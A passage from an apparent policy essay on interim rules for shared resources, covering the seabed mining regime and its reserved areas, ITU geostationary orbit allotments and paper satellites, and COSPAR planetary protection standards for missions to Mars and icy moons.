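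The Moon Agreement briefly had 18 parties. On 5 January 2023 Saudi Arabia gave notice that it would leave a year later, becoming the first state to withdraw from any of the five United Nations space treaties. It gave no reason and was not required to. Less than six months earlier, it had signed the Artemis Accords, whose signatories plan to extract resources while international rules are still under discussion. The preamble to the accords affirms the other four space treaties but omits the Moon Agreement. The timing suggests a connection, though McGill University's commentary also considers American pressure or a wish to tidy up a failed treaty as explanations. Australia and Mexico belong to both the agreement and the accords, and Australia has told COPUOS that it finds them compatible.

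The Moon Agreement has hardly been tested as an interim restraint. The states it binds were not about to mine the Moon, and they have never called the meeting on which its central duty depends.

### From a moratorium vote to a seabed authority

The seabed negotiations began with an explicit moratorium. In December 1969 the General Assembly resolved that, until there was an international regime, states and persons were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and that nobody would recognise claims to it. The vote was 62 in favour and 28 against, with 28 abstentions. Most of the industrial countries that might one day mine the seabed opposed it or abstained, and the United States voted no. Such resolutions do not bind states by themselves, and the countries that mattered most made clear that they did not consider themselves bound. The resolution also weakens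 the claim that the Moon Agreement contains an implicit moratorium, because the Agreement's negotiators in the 1970s had this explicit model available and did not use it.

A year later the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It declared the seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind and called for a treaty. It did not repeat the flat ban on exploitation, presumably part of the reason nobody voted against it. More governments could accept a principle with details to be settled later than an immediate halt.

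The details took until 1982, when Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention put the international seabed, which lawyers call the Area, under the International Seabed Authority. Nobody may mine there without a contract from the Authority. The convention also provided for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. Most industrial countries did not join the convention. The United States voted against it, and several governments passed their own seabed mining laws.

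The American law dates from 1980, before the convention was finished. Congress intended it as a stopgap until a treaty entered into force and barred commercial mining under it before 1988, so it was also a short interim restraint. The law is still in force and is now the legal basis for mining outside the Authority.

By the early 1990s the convention was close to entering into force with hardly any industrialized countries as members. Governments negotiated a second agreement in 1994 that in effect rewrote Part XI.

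| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The Authority limits seabed production to protect mines on land | No production ceiling |
| Technology | Miners must offer their technology to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise and developing countries seek it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise | Members help to finance its first mine | It must begin with joint ventures, and members owe it no funding |
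| Decisions | An assembly with one vote per member sets general policy | The assembly works with a council in which small groups of consumers or investors can block decisions |

Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Russia and China joined between 1994 and 1997. By 2024, the Authority's members were 168 states and the European Union. The negotiators had set aside a council seat for the United States. It signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it.

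Under the revision, developing countries lost most of the redistribution they had won in 1982. In exchange, they got nearly every potential seabed miner into one system and kept the principle that nobody mines without permission. The revision also kept a rule that sets aside seabed for countries that cannot yet use it.

### How the reserved areas work

The sites in question mostly hold polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie loose on the seabed at depths of around 4,000 to 5,000 metres. The International Seabed Authority (2024) describes the procedure for a developed country, or a company that it sponsors, that wants to explore for them:

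1. The applicant surveys an area of no more than 150,000 square kilometres that is rich enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over the survey data.
3. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, checks that the two values match and recommends which part the applicant should get.
4. The council allocates that part to the applicant. The other goes into a "site bank", open only to developing countries and the Enterprise.

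The parts must match in value, not in size. Suppose a company surveys 125,000 square kilometres and finds nodules of the same quality throughout, but packed more densely in the west. It draws its line so that the western site covers 50,000 square kilometres with 12 kilograms of nodules per square metre, and the eastern site 75,000 square kilometres with 8 kilograms:

50,000 km² × 12 kg/m² = 600 million tonnes

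75,000 km² × 8 kg/m² = 600 million tonnes

If the sites cost the same to mine per tonne, the company should not mind which one it keeps. If the Authority takes the eastern site, for example, a developing country can later apply for it without paying for the original survey.

This is how two children share a cake, with one cutting and the other choosing. It discourages cheating. The company might know that the western site holds 700 million tonnes and the eastern one 500 million, but report 600 million for each. If the Authority is equally likely to take either site, the company can expect 600 million tonnes on average, the same as from an honest division. The company gains from misreporting only if it can predict or influence the choice.

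The developing countries have less protection than the children dividing a cake, because the Authority must choose between the two areas using only the contractor's data. When the Authority assessed its reserved areas, it found that some contractors had taken samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart and others up to 100 kilometres apart, with different methods of chemical analysis. It concluded that the data were not good enough to classify the resources properly. Two areas of equal estimated value may therefore differ greatly in real value, and the reserved area could be worth more or less than the other.

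For other types of deposit, where survey data are harder to get, the council lets applicants offer the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture instead of a site. Applicants evidently prefer this option. Every applicant for polymetallic sulphides had chosen it by 2024, and of the four contractors for cobalt-rich crusts, only the Russian ministry gave up an area.

### Who has used them

Contractors had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule areas by 2024, more than twice the size of France. Seven contractors with developing-country sponsors, none of them the Enterprise, had taken up 502,411 square kilometres, or about 36% of this area. The sponsors are Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica.

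Singapore and China are on that list because the seabed rules never define a developing state, so both could apply successfully (Jaeckel 2016). Together they hold 26% of the allocated reserved area. China Minmetals, a state-owned company, chose its blocks from five reserved areas. Some of the ground had come from another Chinese contractor, so China recovered as a developing state part of a site it had given up as an advanced miner.

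Small states have a different problem, since they have neither ships nor capital. The contractors that Nauru and Tonga sponsor hold another 30% between them, but both are owned by The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. How much these countries gain depends on what they can negotiate with the company. The reservation gives them something to bargain with, which they would not have had if the first surveyors had taken everything. But a reserved site is worth little in itself, and nobody has received a share of mining revenue, because commercial mining has not started. In 1979 Ratiner told Congress that four industrial consortia were confident they could extract nodules within several years.

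### The two-year deadline and the American licences

The 1994 negotiators worried that the Authority might block mining by never finishing its rules, so they included a deadline. If a member state gives notice that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, the council has two years to complete the regulations. If it misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the mining plan.

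Nauru gave notice in June 2021, on behalf of its contractor owned by The Metals Company. The two years ran out in July 2023 with the regulations unfinished. States then disagreed over whether the council had to approve an application without regulations or only examine it. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, reports that the council and most states think mining cannot be authorised until regulations are adopted, and that no commercial contract has been approved on the basis of the deadline. More than 35 governments now support a moratorium, a precautionary pause or a ban. The clause was meant to force a decision but has not done so, largely because its drafters did not make clear what happens after the deadline. Anyone designing an if-then trigger or an expiry date for space would face the same problem.

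The delay gave the company a reason to look elsewhere. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act, including for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The United States cannot sponsor companies at the Authority because it has not ratified the convention (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so it can license them only under its own law. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. Its first application for a mining permit covered a block that the Authority had reserved for developing countries and then allocated to the company's Nauruan subsidiary. In an opinion article, *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, James (2026) criticises the American policy as a way around United Nations protections in international waters.

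Neither route had produced a mine by early December 2026. In April the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that neither the United States nor any international organisation had authorised mining in the international seabed. The Authority's council met from 13 to 24 July, put off its mining rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

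The American process has moved faster. NOAA certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, the first such certification since President Trump took office, and conservation groups sued on 30 September. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), their case rests on the procedural claim that NOAA withheld documents that the 1980 act requires it to make public. The company said in November that it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported, and its shares rose 13% that morning.

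Others are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp., another Vancouver company, passed an initial NOAA review in June (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). On 4 December the company announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant (Deep Sea Minerals Corp., 2026).

The common heritage principle does not apply to the US federal waters where the government awarded exploration leases in November 2026. The leases cover 31.5 million acres, for which a company bid $6 million (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

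### What a trustee can do about a powerful non-member

The Authority cannot stop an American-licensed ship. It has no navy, and the United States never agreed to its jurisdiction or to that of the convention's special court for seabed disputes. The Authority could ask the court for an advisory opinion, and its members could argue that common heritage has become customary law that binds everyone. The United States would answer that it has objected since 1969 and that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. Even a clear ruling against the United States would need someone to enforce it.

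Refusing to recognise the miner's title may work better. The convention forbids members to recognise rights over seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside the system, so in principle nodules mined under an American permit have no lawful owner in some 170 jurisdictions. A mining company needs ships, insurance, lenders, smelters and customers, and many of these are in member countries. The Metals Company has relied on a collector ship belonging to Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, which is a member. If Switzerland, Japan and the European Union all closed their ports, firms and markets to this metal, mining it would cost much more. But the Authority can only urge them to do so. Each government would have to decide whether protecting the seabed regime was worth risking a quarrel with Washington, and the United States could weaken the boycott by building its own processing plants.

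The Authority has some direct power over companies that want to stay in both systems. It can suspend or end a contract for serious violations, and it decides whether to extend one that expires. The extension it granted in July suggests that the council is reluctant to take away disputed contracts. That may be prudent, since a company with no contract left to lose has less reason to respect the Authority's rules.

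Members could also offer the United States better terms to join, as they did in 1994. That revision met most American objections, but the country still did not join, so developing countries might give up more in further concessions and gain nothing. The revision did, however, leave the United States almost the only potential miner outside the system. China holds more exploration contracts from the Authority than any other country, which gives it a reason to defend them. But one profitable American mine could lead governments that had waited for the rules to reconsider, as they watched a competitor take the best nodules without paying into the common fund.

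A trustee for space resources would probably have less leverage than the Authority. Miners have to bring seabed metal ashore and sell it, and it is likely to pass through a country that belongs to the system. Ice that a company turns into rocket fuel on the Moon, or metal that it builds into a factory in orbit, may never enter another country's territory or market. A state with its own rockets and its own uses for the material could manage without anyone else recognizing its title.

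## Orbital positions reserved for countries without satellites

Commercial satellites have been in orbit for decades, so the positions that governments reserved there for latecomers have been tested much harder than the reserved areas on the seabed. These positions are in geostationary orbit, a ring 35,786 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it appears motionless from the ground, and a fixed rooftop dish can point at it for years.

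### Why position and frequency are scarce together

The ring is about 265,000 kilometres round, or 736 kilometres for each degree, which leaves plenty of room for the satellites themselves. The shortage comes from radio. When two satellites send on the same frequency to the same place, a dish on the ground can tell them apart only if its beam is narrower than the gap between them. A rule of thumb gives the width of the beam:

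beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ dish diameter

At 11 gigahertz (GHz) the wavelength is 2.7 centimetres. A dish 2.7 metres across therefore has a beam about 0.7 degrees wide, and a 60-centimetre home dish has a beam about 3.2 degrees wide. If satellites must be three degrees apart, only 120 can use a given frequency around the whole geostationary ring, and only part of the ring is visible from any one country.

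Satellites can be placed closer together if they use different frequencies or aim narrow beams at different regions. A useful "slot" therefore combines a position, a frequency band and a coverage area. A country with a position but no frequencies free of interference could not run a service from it.

### First to file

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, administers the treaty that governs these slots, the Radio Regulations. Governments revise the treaty every few years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. For most frequencies it sets up a queue:

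1. A government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a technical description of the network that it or one of its companies wants to operate.
2. The Bureau publishes the filing and identifies the networks it might disturb.
3. The government negotiates with those that filed earlier, a process called coordination. The newcomer generally has to adapt.
4. The operator brings the satellite into use within seven years of the filing, and the Bureau enters its frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register. Later arrivals then have to protect it from interference.

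Registering a slot does not give an operator ownership of it, but the operator can keep its priority indefinitely by replacing ageing satellites. The ITU cannot fine or jam anyone who ignores the register. It rarely needs to, because interference usually spoils both parties' signals, which gives each a selfish reason to comply. A miner with sole access to a lunar deposit would not have that reason.

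The queue favours whoever is ready first. According to an ITU overview, the rules rest on efficient use and equitable access, two principles in Article 44 of the ITU's constitution. A first-come rule serves efficiency fairly well, since slots go to operators that can use them, but it serves equitable access less well. In the 1970s, few developing countries could file, and many feared that the good slots would be gone by the time they could.

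### The Bogotá Declaration

On 3 December 1976 the equatorial countries Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire, with Brazil observing, declared that the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory belonged to them. Anyone wanting to keep a satellite there would need their permission.

The equatorial countries based their claim to the geostationary orbit on United Nations resolutions that recognise each state's sovereignty over its natural resources. They argued that the orbit was such a resource, and that it was not part of outer space because it existed only through the Earth's gravity. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans national appropriation, would then not apply. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* records that they considered the parts of the orbit above the high seas to be the common heritage of mankind.

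The legal argument was weak. Every orbit, including the Moon's, depends on gravity, so the same reasoning would remove most of the nearby solar system from the treaty. The signatories also had no way to remove a satellite. Their claim offered little to other developing countries, such as India or Egypt, because it would have moved the advantage from states with rockets to states on the equator.

Oberst (2002) writes in *Equitable Access To Space* that other governments never took the claim seriously. Colombia still referred to it at the 2015 radio conference, where a group of delegations replied in the ITU record that the conference could not recognise it. They added that Article 44's mention of the "geographical situation of particular countries" creates no preferential right to the orbit.

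### The plans of 1977, 1983 and 1988

Developing countries did better by asking for reserved slots than the equatorial states did by claiming sovereignty. Governments adopted the first plan in early 1977, weeks after the Bogotá Declaration, at a conference they had already scheduled. The plan divided frequencies around 12 GHz for satellite television in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania, giving each country a position, channels and a beam. Governments agreed to it before commercial satellite television to homes had begun in these bands. The Americas adopted their own plan in 1983.

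The plan of 1988, in Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations, covers links between fixed ground stations, such as telephone and data traffic. Its purpose, in the ITU text, is to "guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access". Each national entry, called an allotment, contains:

- a nominal position on the ring;
- 800 megahertz of spectrum for sending signals up and the same amount for sending them down;
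- a service area that covers the country's own territory.

Satellite operators had made little use of these frequencies by 1988. The busiest commercial bands stayed under the first-come rule. That made the plan much easier for industrial countries to accept, because it limited their future growth without taking away what they already had.

Nearly every ITU member has an allotment, but the 1988 plan works poorly for countries that did not exist when governments drew it up. In March 2025 seven members had none, including Estonia, Eritrea and Timor-Leste, according to ITU's *Reports called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). Two years earlier, the plan still had an entry under the code for the former Yugoslavia, while Serbia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina and North Macedonia were applying for their own allotments. Their applications conflicted with satellite networks added since 1988.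 A reserve for people who cannot yet claim their share has to leave part of the resource unassigned, and the plan did not leave enough.

### How an allotment becomes a working satellite

Before a government can use an allotment, it has to convert that entitlement into an assignment, which is permission to transmit with particular technical characteristics. It describes the intended network to the Bureau, which checks whether the network stays within the allotment and whether it would interfere with anyone else's. If the network passes both checks, the Bureau adds it to a list, and it is protected against systems filed later. If the government wants more than its allotment provides, such as a beam that also covers its neighbours, it needs the agreement of the countries affected. The operator has eight years to bring the network into use, one more than under the ordinary procedure.

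A country keeps its entitlement even if its satellite project fails. Under ITU rules, if a government cancels an assignment converted from its allotment, the Bureau puts the allotment back in the plan. A country can also file for an extra network in the same bands without giving up its allotment. An allotment has no deadline until its holder starts to convert it, whereas first-come priority lapses if the operator misses its deadline.

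Few countries have converted their allotments into assignments. ITU (2023) lists about 230 allotments, including separate ones for overseas territories, and marks 9 as converted in the lower-frequency bands, near 4 and 7 GHz, and 15 in the higher ones, between 10.7 and 13.25 GHz. The converted allotments belonged to ten states: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. After 35 years, no African or South American country had a converted allotment on the list.

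These figures understate how much the reserve has been worth, because a country may use satellites in other bands or may have converted an allotment and later cancelled it. Even so, the main intended beneficiaries have almost certainly not used the reserve. The obvious reason is that a communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a beam that covers only one small country reaches too few customers to pay for it. Most governments can rent capacity on someone else's satellite for far less.

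The plan's technical assumptions are also dated. It assumes ground dishes 5.5 metres across in the lower bands and 2.7 metres in the higher ones, much larger than the terminals most customers now want. Smaller dishes have wider beams, so they pick up more interference from neighbouring satellites. A conference updated some parameters in 2007, but ITU's 2025 report still describes several as obsolete.

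Countries can pool their entitlements to build a shared satellite. Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU agreed in January 2025 to help the 16 members of the Southern African Development Community with frequency coordination for geostationary slots. A shared satellite would have a bigger market than a national one, but its owners would have to agree on who pays for it.

### Entitlements that decayed

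An unused allotment can lose its value while its owner does nothing. Other governments may add networks in the planned bands if the governments whose entries would suffer interference agree. For many years, the rules often treated silence as agreement. A ministry with two radio engineers could miss a technical notice and so accept interference that made its reserved slot nearly useless.

The ITU assesses a country's television entry by its protection margin, which falls below zero when calculated interference exceeds the permitted level. Uganda's worst margin fell from 3.6 decibels in 2000 to about −22 by May 2023, meaning calculated interference was some 170 times the permitted level. The calculation includes networks recorded by the ITU whether or not they are transmitting, so actual interference may have been lower, but an investor would still check those records before paying for a satellite.

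The 1988 plan held up better, and ITU's 2025 report finds that most of its allotments have lost little. But in the higher bands, the 2023 tables list presumed agreement as the cause of decline for 23 entries, ten of them African. The plan's target is a wanted signal 21 decibels stronger than all interference combined, or about 126 times as strong. At the worst point in Malawi's service area, calculated interference was eight times as strong as the signal.

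Governments began repairs at a 2019 conference, which let countries with badly degraded television entries look for replacements ahead of other applicants. Of 55 eligible countries, 45 applied and 41 succeeded, and the 2023 conference added their new entries to the plans. Uganda's new slot, at 26.6° west, had a worst margin of about −5 decibels when it entered the list. That margin falls short of full protection, but interference would be about three times the permitted level instead of 170 times.

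The 2023 conference also stopped treating an affected government's silence as consent where the harm would exceed a set tolerance. The government now has to agree explicitly, according to the ITU. Another new procedure lets countries restore damaged allotments in the 1988 plan, and two had done so by March 2025. No country had used a special procedure from 2019 meant to help countries obtain a more useful network in the 1988 bands, and preferential rules like these do little for a government that has no satellite project.

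### Tonga and the paper satellites

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, made more use of the ordinary queue than of its reserved slot. In March 1990 it filed for sixteen geostationary positions, far more than it could need for its own telephone calls. After objections it pursued fewer, and a company, Tongasat, marketed them to foreign operators, which paid to use them. As of 2023, Tonga had still not converted its reserved allotment at 128° west.

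Tonga can fairly be described both as a poor country that used the rules as well as rich ones did and as a speculator in a shared resource. The first-come rule does not distinguish between an operator with a satellite under construction and a government that hopes to lease out its position.

The satellite industry calls filings of the second kind "paper satellites". They cost little to make, and genuine operators have to coordinate around them for years. In 2002, Oberst described a "flood" of them and said the ITU's procedures were obviously failing to keep up. Over time, the ITU responded with fees, demands for evidence of a real project and stricter tests of whether a satellite is in use. An operator can try to satisfy such tests with an old spacecraft. Tonga moved one to 70° east, and Via Satellite's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that doubters could see the spacecraft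 as a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away.

Tonga's own communications eventually improved through a submarine cable from Fiji. Its satellite traffic had never exceeded 20 megabits per second. By August 2017, after the cable arrived, international traffic had reached 1.2 gigabits per second, 60 times as much, according to slides Tonga presented at an ITU meeting. By then, Tongasat had lost its exclusive right to handle the kingdom's filings.

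The rules that remove paper satellites also hurt slow but genuine applicants. A developing country may need more than seven years to find finance, a manufacturer and customers, and it now spends part of that time waiting for the ITU. ITU's *Report to the thirty-third meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026) states that coordination requests take 14 months to process instead of the required four, and attributes the delay to a staff shortage.

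### Low orbit has deadlines but no reserve

Satellites in low orbit move across the sky, so they don't need fixed orbital positions. They still share frequencies, and priority also depends on the filing date. Governments have never adopted a plan that reserves low-orbit capacity for countries without satellites. Foreign companies do file through small states. For example, SpaceX filed a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga in 2023, according to Space Intel Report.

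Before 2019 an operator could secure the frequencies for a constellation of thousands by launching a single satellite within seven years. The radio conference that year added milestones for constellations in the main commercial bands. Here is how they would apply to a filing for 10,000 satellites:

| Years after filing | Share required in orbit | Satellites required | If the operator falls short |
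|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 1,000 | The filing shrinks to ten times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 50% | 5,000 | It shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| 14 | 100% | 10,000 | It shrinks to the number in orbit |

An operator with 600 satellites in orbit after nine years would keep a filing for 6,000. The penalty is proportionate, and easy to apply because other countries can track satellites from the ground.

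The ITU sometimes makes exceptions to its deadlines. In November 2026 it gave Open Cosmos, a British satellite company, more time for its broadband network but cut the constellation by half, according to Space Intel Report. That seems a sensible compromise, since the company gave up part of its claim in return for the delay.

Milestones prevent anyone from holding a large claim without using it, but they do not limit how much an operator may claim if it can launch fast enough. They also give operators a reason to launch sooner. This suits companies with their own rockets, including those that now want to put data centres in orbit. For a country with no satellites, the main effect is that some abandoned capacity becomes available again, and faster operators can file for it.

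### The proposals for 2027

The next radio conference will take place in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027, according to Maniewicz's *Opening Remarks* (2025). It will consider equitable access to frequencies between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz, which operators want for fast broadband. The African Telecommunications Union put the subject on the agenda because it feared that early filings would shut out developing countries.

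*WRC-27 agenda item 1.6* (Mchunu, 2025) describes the main groups' positions. The United States supports no change. Defenders of the present rule argue that it has led to efficient use of the orbit, and that abandoning it would upend the Radio Regulations without a workable alternative. China and, to some extent, European governments support preferential treatment for countries with no network in these bands and few or no pending filings. The African countries want a fuller procedure for promoting equitable access but have avoided asking for another advance plan like the one from 1988.

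Montenegro, Croatia, Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina have come closest to proposing a new reserve. Their proposal would entitle each country to at least one national geostationary network exempt from the seven-year deadline, plus a part in a multinational network that would have to meet it. This would protect countries that need more time while pushing them to pool their resources, but it would also bring back the problem of unused slots.

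The Uganda Communications Commission's *Brief of AI 1.6* (2026), where "AI" stands for agenda item, sets out the four methods that governments had before them by June 2026. One method includes measures against hoarding and would let the Bureau join coordination talks as an observer and technical adviser. An option under another method would extend the deadline for favoured applicants, perhaps to the eight years that the older plans allow. Both would leave existing networks undisturbed, which makes agreement more likely, but each filing that arrives before the conference reduces the potential value of a preference. Governments will discuss the subject again at ITU's *2nd Inter-regional Information Session on WRC-27 Preparation* on 14–16 December 2026.

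### What the reserve protected and what it left idle

By 2023, countries with satellite industries were heavily using the bands reserved under the 1988 plan, in the gaps between allotments that most of the holders had never used. Governments had 126 networks on the list for the plan's higher bands, most of them additional systems. France and Russia accounted for 47, including networks filed for the intergovernmental organisations Eutelsat and Intersputnik. The only African entries were two that Côte d'Ivoire filed for RASCOM, a regional satellite organisation.

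Such sharing is probably better than leaving the bands unused for decades, but the more networks a regulator lets into the gaps, the less protection remains for a country that starts using its reserved position late. A strict reserve would have wasted more capacity, but the looser one let some entitlements degrade until governments had to restore them. They could do so because these countries already had an entry in the plan, whereas under the ordinary rule a country that had never filed would have had nothing to restore.

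Mistakes in allocating radio capacity are also easier to correct than mistakes with most other space resources would be. A frequency does not degrade if it sits idle for 35 years, and a network that occupies it can move or shut down. The main loss from an unused slot is the service it could have provided in the meantime. Governments could therefore give Uganda a new slot decades after the first plan, but they could not reallocate lunar ice that someone had already used up.

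## Planetary protection rules that space agencies follow voluntarily

Space agencies practice planetary protection, which means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and keeping any life from other worlds away from Earth. Nobody could clear Earth's bacteria off Mars once they had begun to grow there, whereas governments can move a satellite network to another frequency. The international rules are voluntary, but agencies have mostly followed them since the 1960s, at some cost to themselves.

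### A scientific committee and a broad treaty duty

The rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which the International Council of Scientific Unions set up in 1958. COSPAR cannot fine an agency, inspect a spacecraft or stop a launch. In the current policy, COSPAR (2026) describes its rules as an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard".

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty binds states to explore celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to adopt appropriate measures where necessary. The treaty does not define harmful contamination or set numerical limits, so COSPAR's policy provides both. A government that follows the policy has good evidence that it is meeting its duty, but departing from the policy does not automatically break the treaty. The European Space Agency (ESA) must respect Article IX because all its member states are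 parties to the treaty, as ESA's *Planetary Protection* explains.

A panel of scientists and agency staff drafts changes to the policy, and COSPAR's bureau approves them. In 2025 the panel had American, Chinese, Russian, Indian, Japanese and European members. It endorsed the current text that October, after discussions that had run since at least April 2024, and the bureau approved it a month later. COPUOS, by comparison, has been working on its mining principles since 2021.

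COSPAR's planetary protection policy is meant to protect only the search for life, research into life's origins, and Earth. It is not meant to preserve landscapes or save resources for later arrivals.

### Five categories of mission

A mission's category depends on its destination and on whether it will fly past, orbit, land or come back.

| Category | Missions | What the mission team has to do |
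|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of little interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Keep basic records and plan a trajectory that avoids accidental impacts |
| II | Most missions to the Moon, Venus, comets and the giant planets | Also record where the craft lands or crashes and, for lunar landings, report organic material |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and of icy worlds such as Europa | Also build the craft in a cleanroom and limit the chance of a crash or the number of microbes aboard |
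| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Also count microbes and, for some missions, sterilise parts of the craft |
| V | Any mission that returns samples to Earth | Meet the outbound category and, if the samples might contain life, contain or sterilise everything that touched the other world |

A Mars orbiter's team can comply either by showing that the chance of hitting Mars is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the following 30, or by building the orbiter as clean as a lander. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA took the second route with MAVEN, an orbiter it lost contact with in December 2025. MAVEN will therefore have met the standard even if it eventually crashes.

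Category V has the strictest numerical limits. According to Sinibaldi (2026) in *Testing the hypothesis*, ESA's planned orbiter for returning Martian samples to Earth must keep the chance of releasing an unsterilised particle 50 nanometres or larger below one in a million.

### Limits for Mars and for icy moons

For Mars missions, COSPAR's standard is based on a count of bacterial spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive heat and dryness. Technicians swab the hardware, heat the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes to kill less hardy microbes, and count what grows in a dish over the next 72 hours. The test misses most microbes, but it gives every agency the same measure.

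- An ordinary lander (category IVa) may carry at most 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. The limit rises to 500,000 when the count includes spores sealed inside materials and joints.
- A lander that looks for living organisms (IVb) may carry at most 30 on its surfaces. Alternatively, the team can apply that limit only to the parts that collect and analyse samples, provided it keeps them from being recontaminated.
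- The same limit of 30 applies to a craft entering a "special region" (IVc), a place where Earth microbes might be able to grow.

For icy worlds, the new policy uses a probability. An orbiter or lander must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a living Earth organism into any environment warmer than −28°C, the temperature below which no known Earth organism can replicate. On Europa, that mainly means the ocean under the ice. Suppose an orbiter has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing there, a 1 in 50 chance that anything alive survives the crash, and a 1 in 10 chance that a survivor reaches the ocean in time:

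1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/50,000

The mission passes, if the three estimates are right.

"In time" means within what COSPAR calls the period of biological exploration. This period lasts 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds, and 50 years from launch for Mars. Scientists calculated that material from a crash on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough surroundings, so ESA could classify its planned visit under the lighter rules.

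These periods make planetary protection an interim restraint, intended to last until scientists have had a chance to look for life. But the Mars period restarts with every launch. The obligations for a lander launched in 2028 run until 2078, so the restraint as a whole won't expire as long as agencies keep sending spacecraft.

### Reducing 30 million spores to 30

A hypothetical lander that will search for life on Mars has 1,000 square metres of surface and carries 30,000 spores per square metre before cleaning, or 30 million in total. The starting count and the kill rates in this example are invented, but the final limit is COSPAR's.

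1. **Cleaning.** Technicians wipe the surfaces with alcohol and remove 99% of the spores. That leaves 300,000, or 300 per square metre, which is just enough for an ordinary lander.
2. **Heating.** Engineers measure dry heat by the time it takes to kill 90% of spores. If that is ten hours at the chosen temperature, 30 hours reduces the count by 90% three times over, to 300.
3. **Radiation.** A dose that kills another 90% leaves 30.

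Engineers choose the treatment to suit the part, because some materials tolerate heat badly and others degrade under radiation. Swabbing cannot find the last 30 spores, so COSPAR lets the team count spores before sterilisation and calculate how many survive from the known kill rate, which must be at least 10,000-fold. Compliance therefore depends on honest records as well as on clean hardware.

### What Viking did and what compliance costs

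NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, set the standard for planetary protection. Engineers assembled them in cleanrooms, reduced the spores to roughly today's limit for ordinary landers, and sealed each lander in a protective shell. They then baked the sealed lander at about 112°C for around 30 hours and kept the shell closed until it had left Earth. Every battery, circuit board and instrument had to survive the heat. By a common estimate, this added about a tenth to the cost of the programme, which was roughly $1 billion at the time, but the share depends on how much of the extra design and testing one counts.

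Planetary protection has cost later missions less, partly because few have needed to sterilise a whole lander. Sinibaldi, ESA's planetary protection officer, estimates that it takes up to about 5% of the total cost of ESA's Mars landers and well below 1% for its Jupiter orbiter. More than half of the landers' planetary protection spending goes on facilities and new methods. For Beagle 2, Europe's first Mars lander, the share may have been 10% to 15% because it needed a new cleanroom, which turned out to be too small for the next project. Sinibaldi could not publish absolute costs, so outsiders cannot check these percentages.

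Following the rules still takes considerable work. ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover, which will drill for signs of life, has required about 12,205 spore tests. The limit for the path that samples take through the rover is 0.03 spores per square metre, 10,000 times stricter than for an ordinary surface. In 2026 ESA also baked the mission's 74-kilogram parachute to sterilise it (Schreiber, 2026, *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin Parachute Baked Sterile at ESTEC*).

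### Why agencies comply without a penalty

Agencies follow the rules mainly because contamination would spoil their own results. A team that spends billions looking for life on Mars could mistake bacteria from its own cleanroom for Martian life. The Rosalind Franklin rover's instruments would need very clean hardware even if COSPAR did not exist. Carelessness by other agencies could also ruin the evidence, so each agency benefits when the rest comply.

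Until recently, only a few government agencies could reach another planet, and their specialists knew one another. COSPAR asks agencies to submit a protection plan for review before launch, when they can still change the design, then to report within six months of launch and again within a year of the mission's end. In January 2026, for instance, NASA reported to COSPAR's panel that its Juno probe could no longer hit Europa by accident. NASA has also long made compliance a condition of contributing money, instruments or services to another agency's mission, so a partner that ignored the rules could lose much more than it saved on cleaning.

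Agencies have sometimes given up spacecraft as well. NASA steered Galileo into Jupiter in 2003 and Cassini into Saturn in 2017 so that neither would later crash into a moon with an ocean. NASA lost little by doing this, since both spacecraft were running out of propellant.

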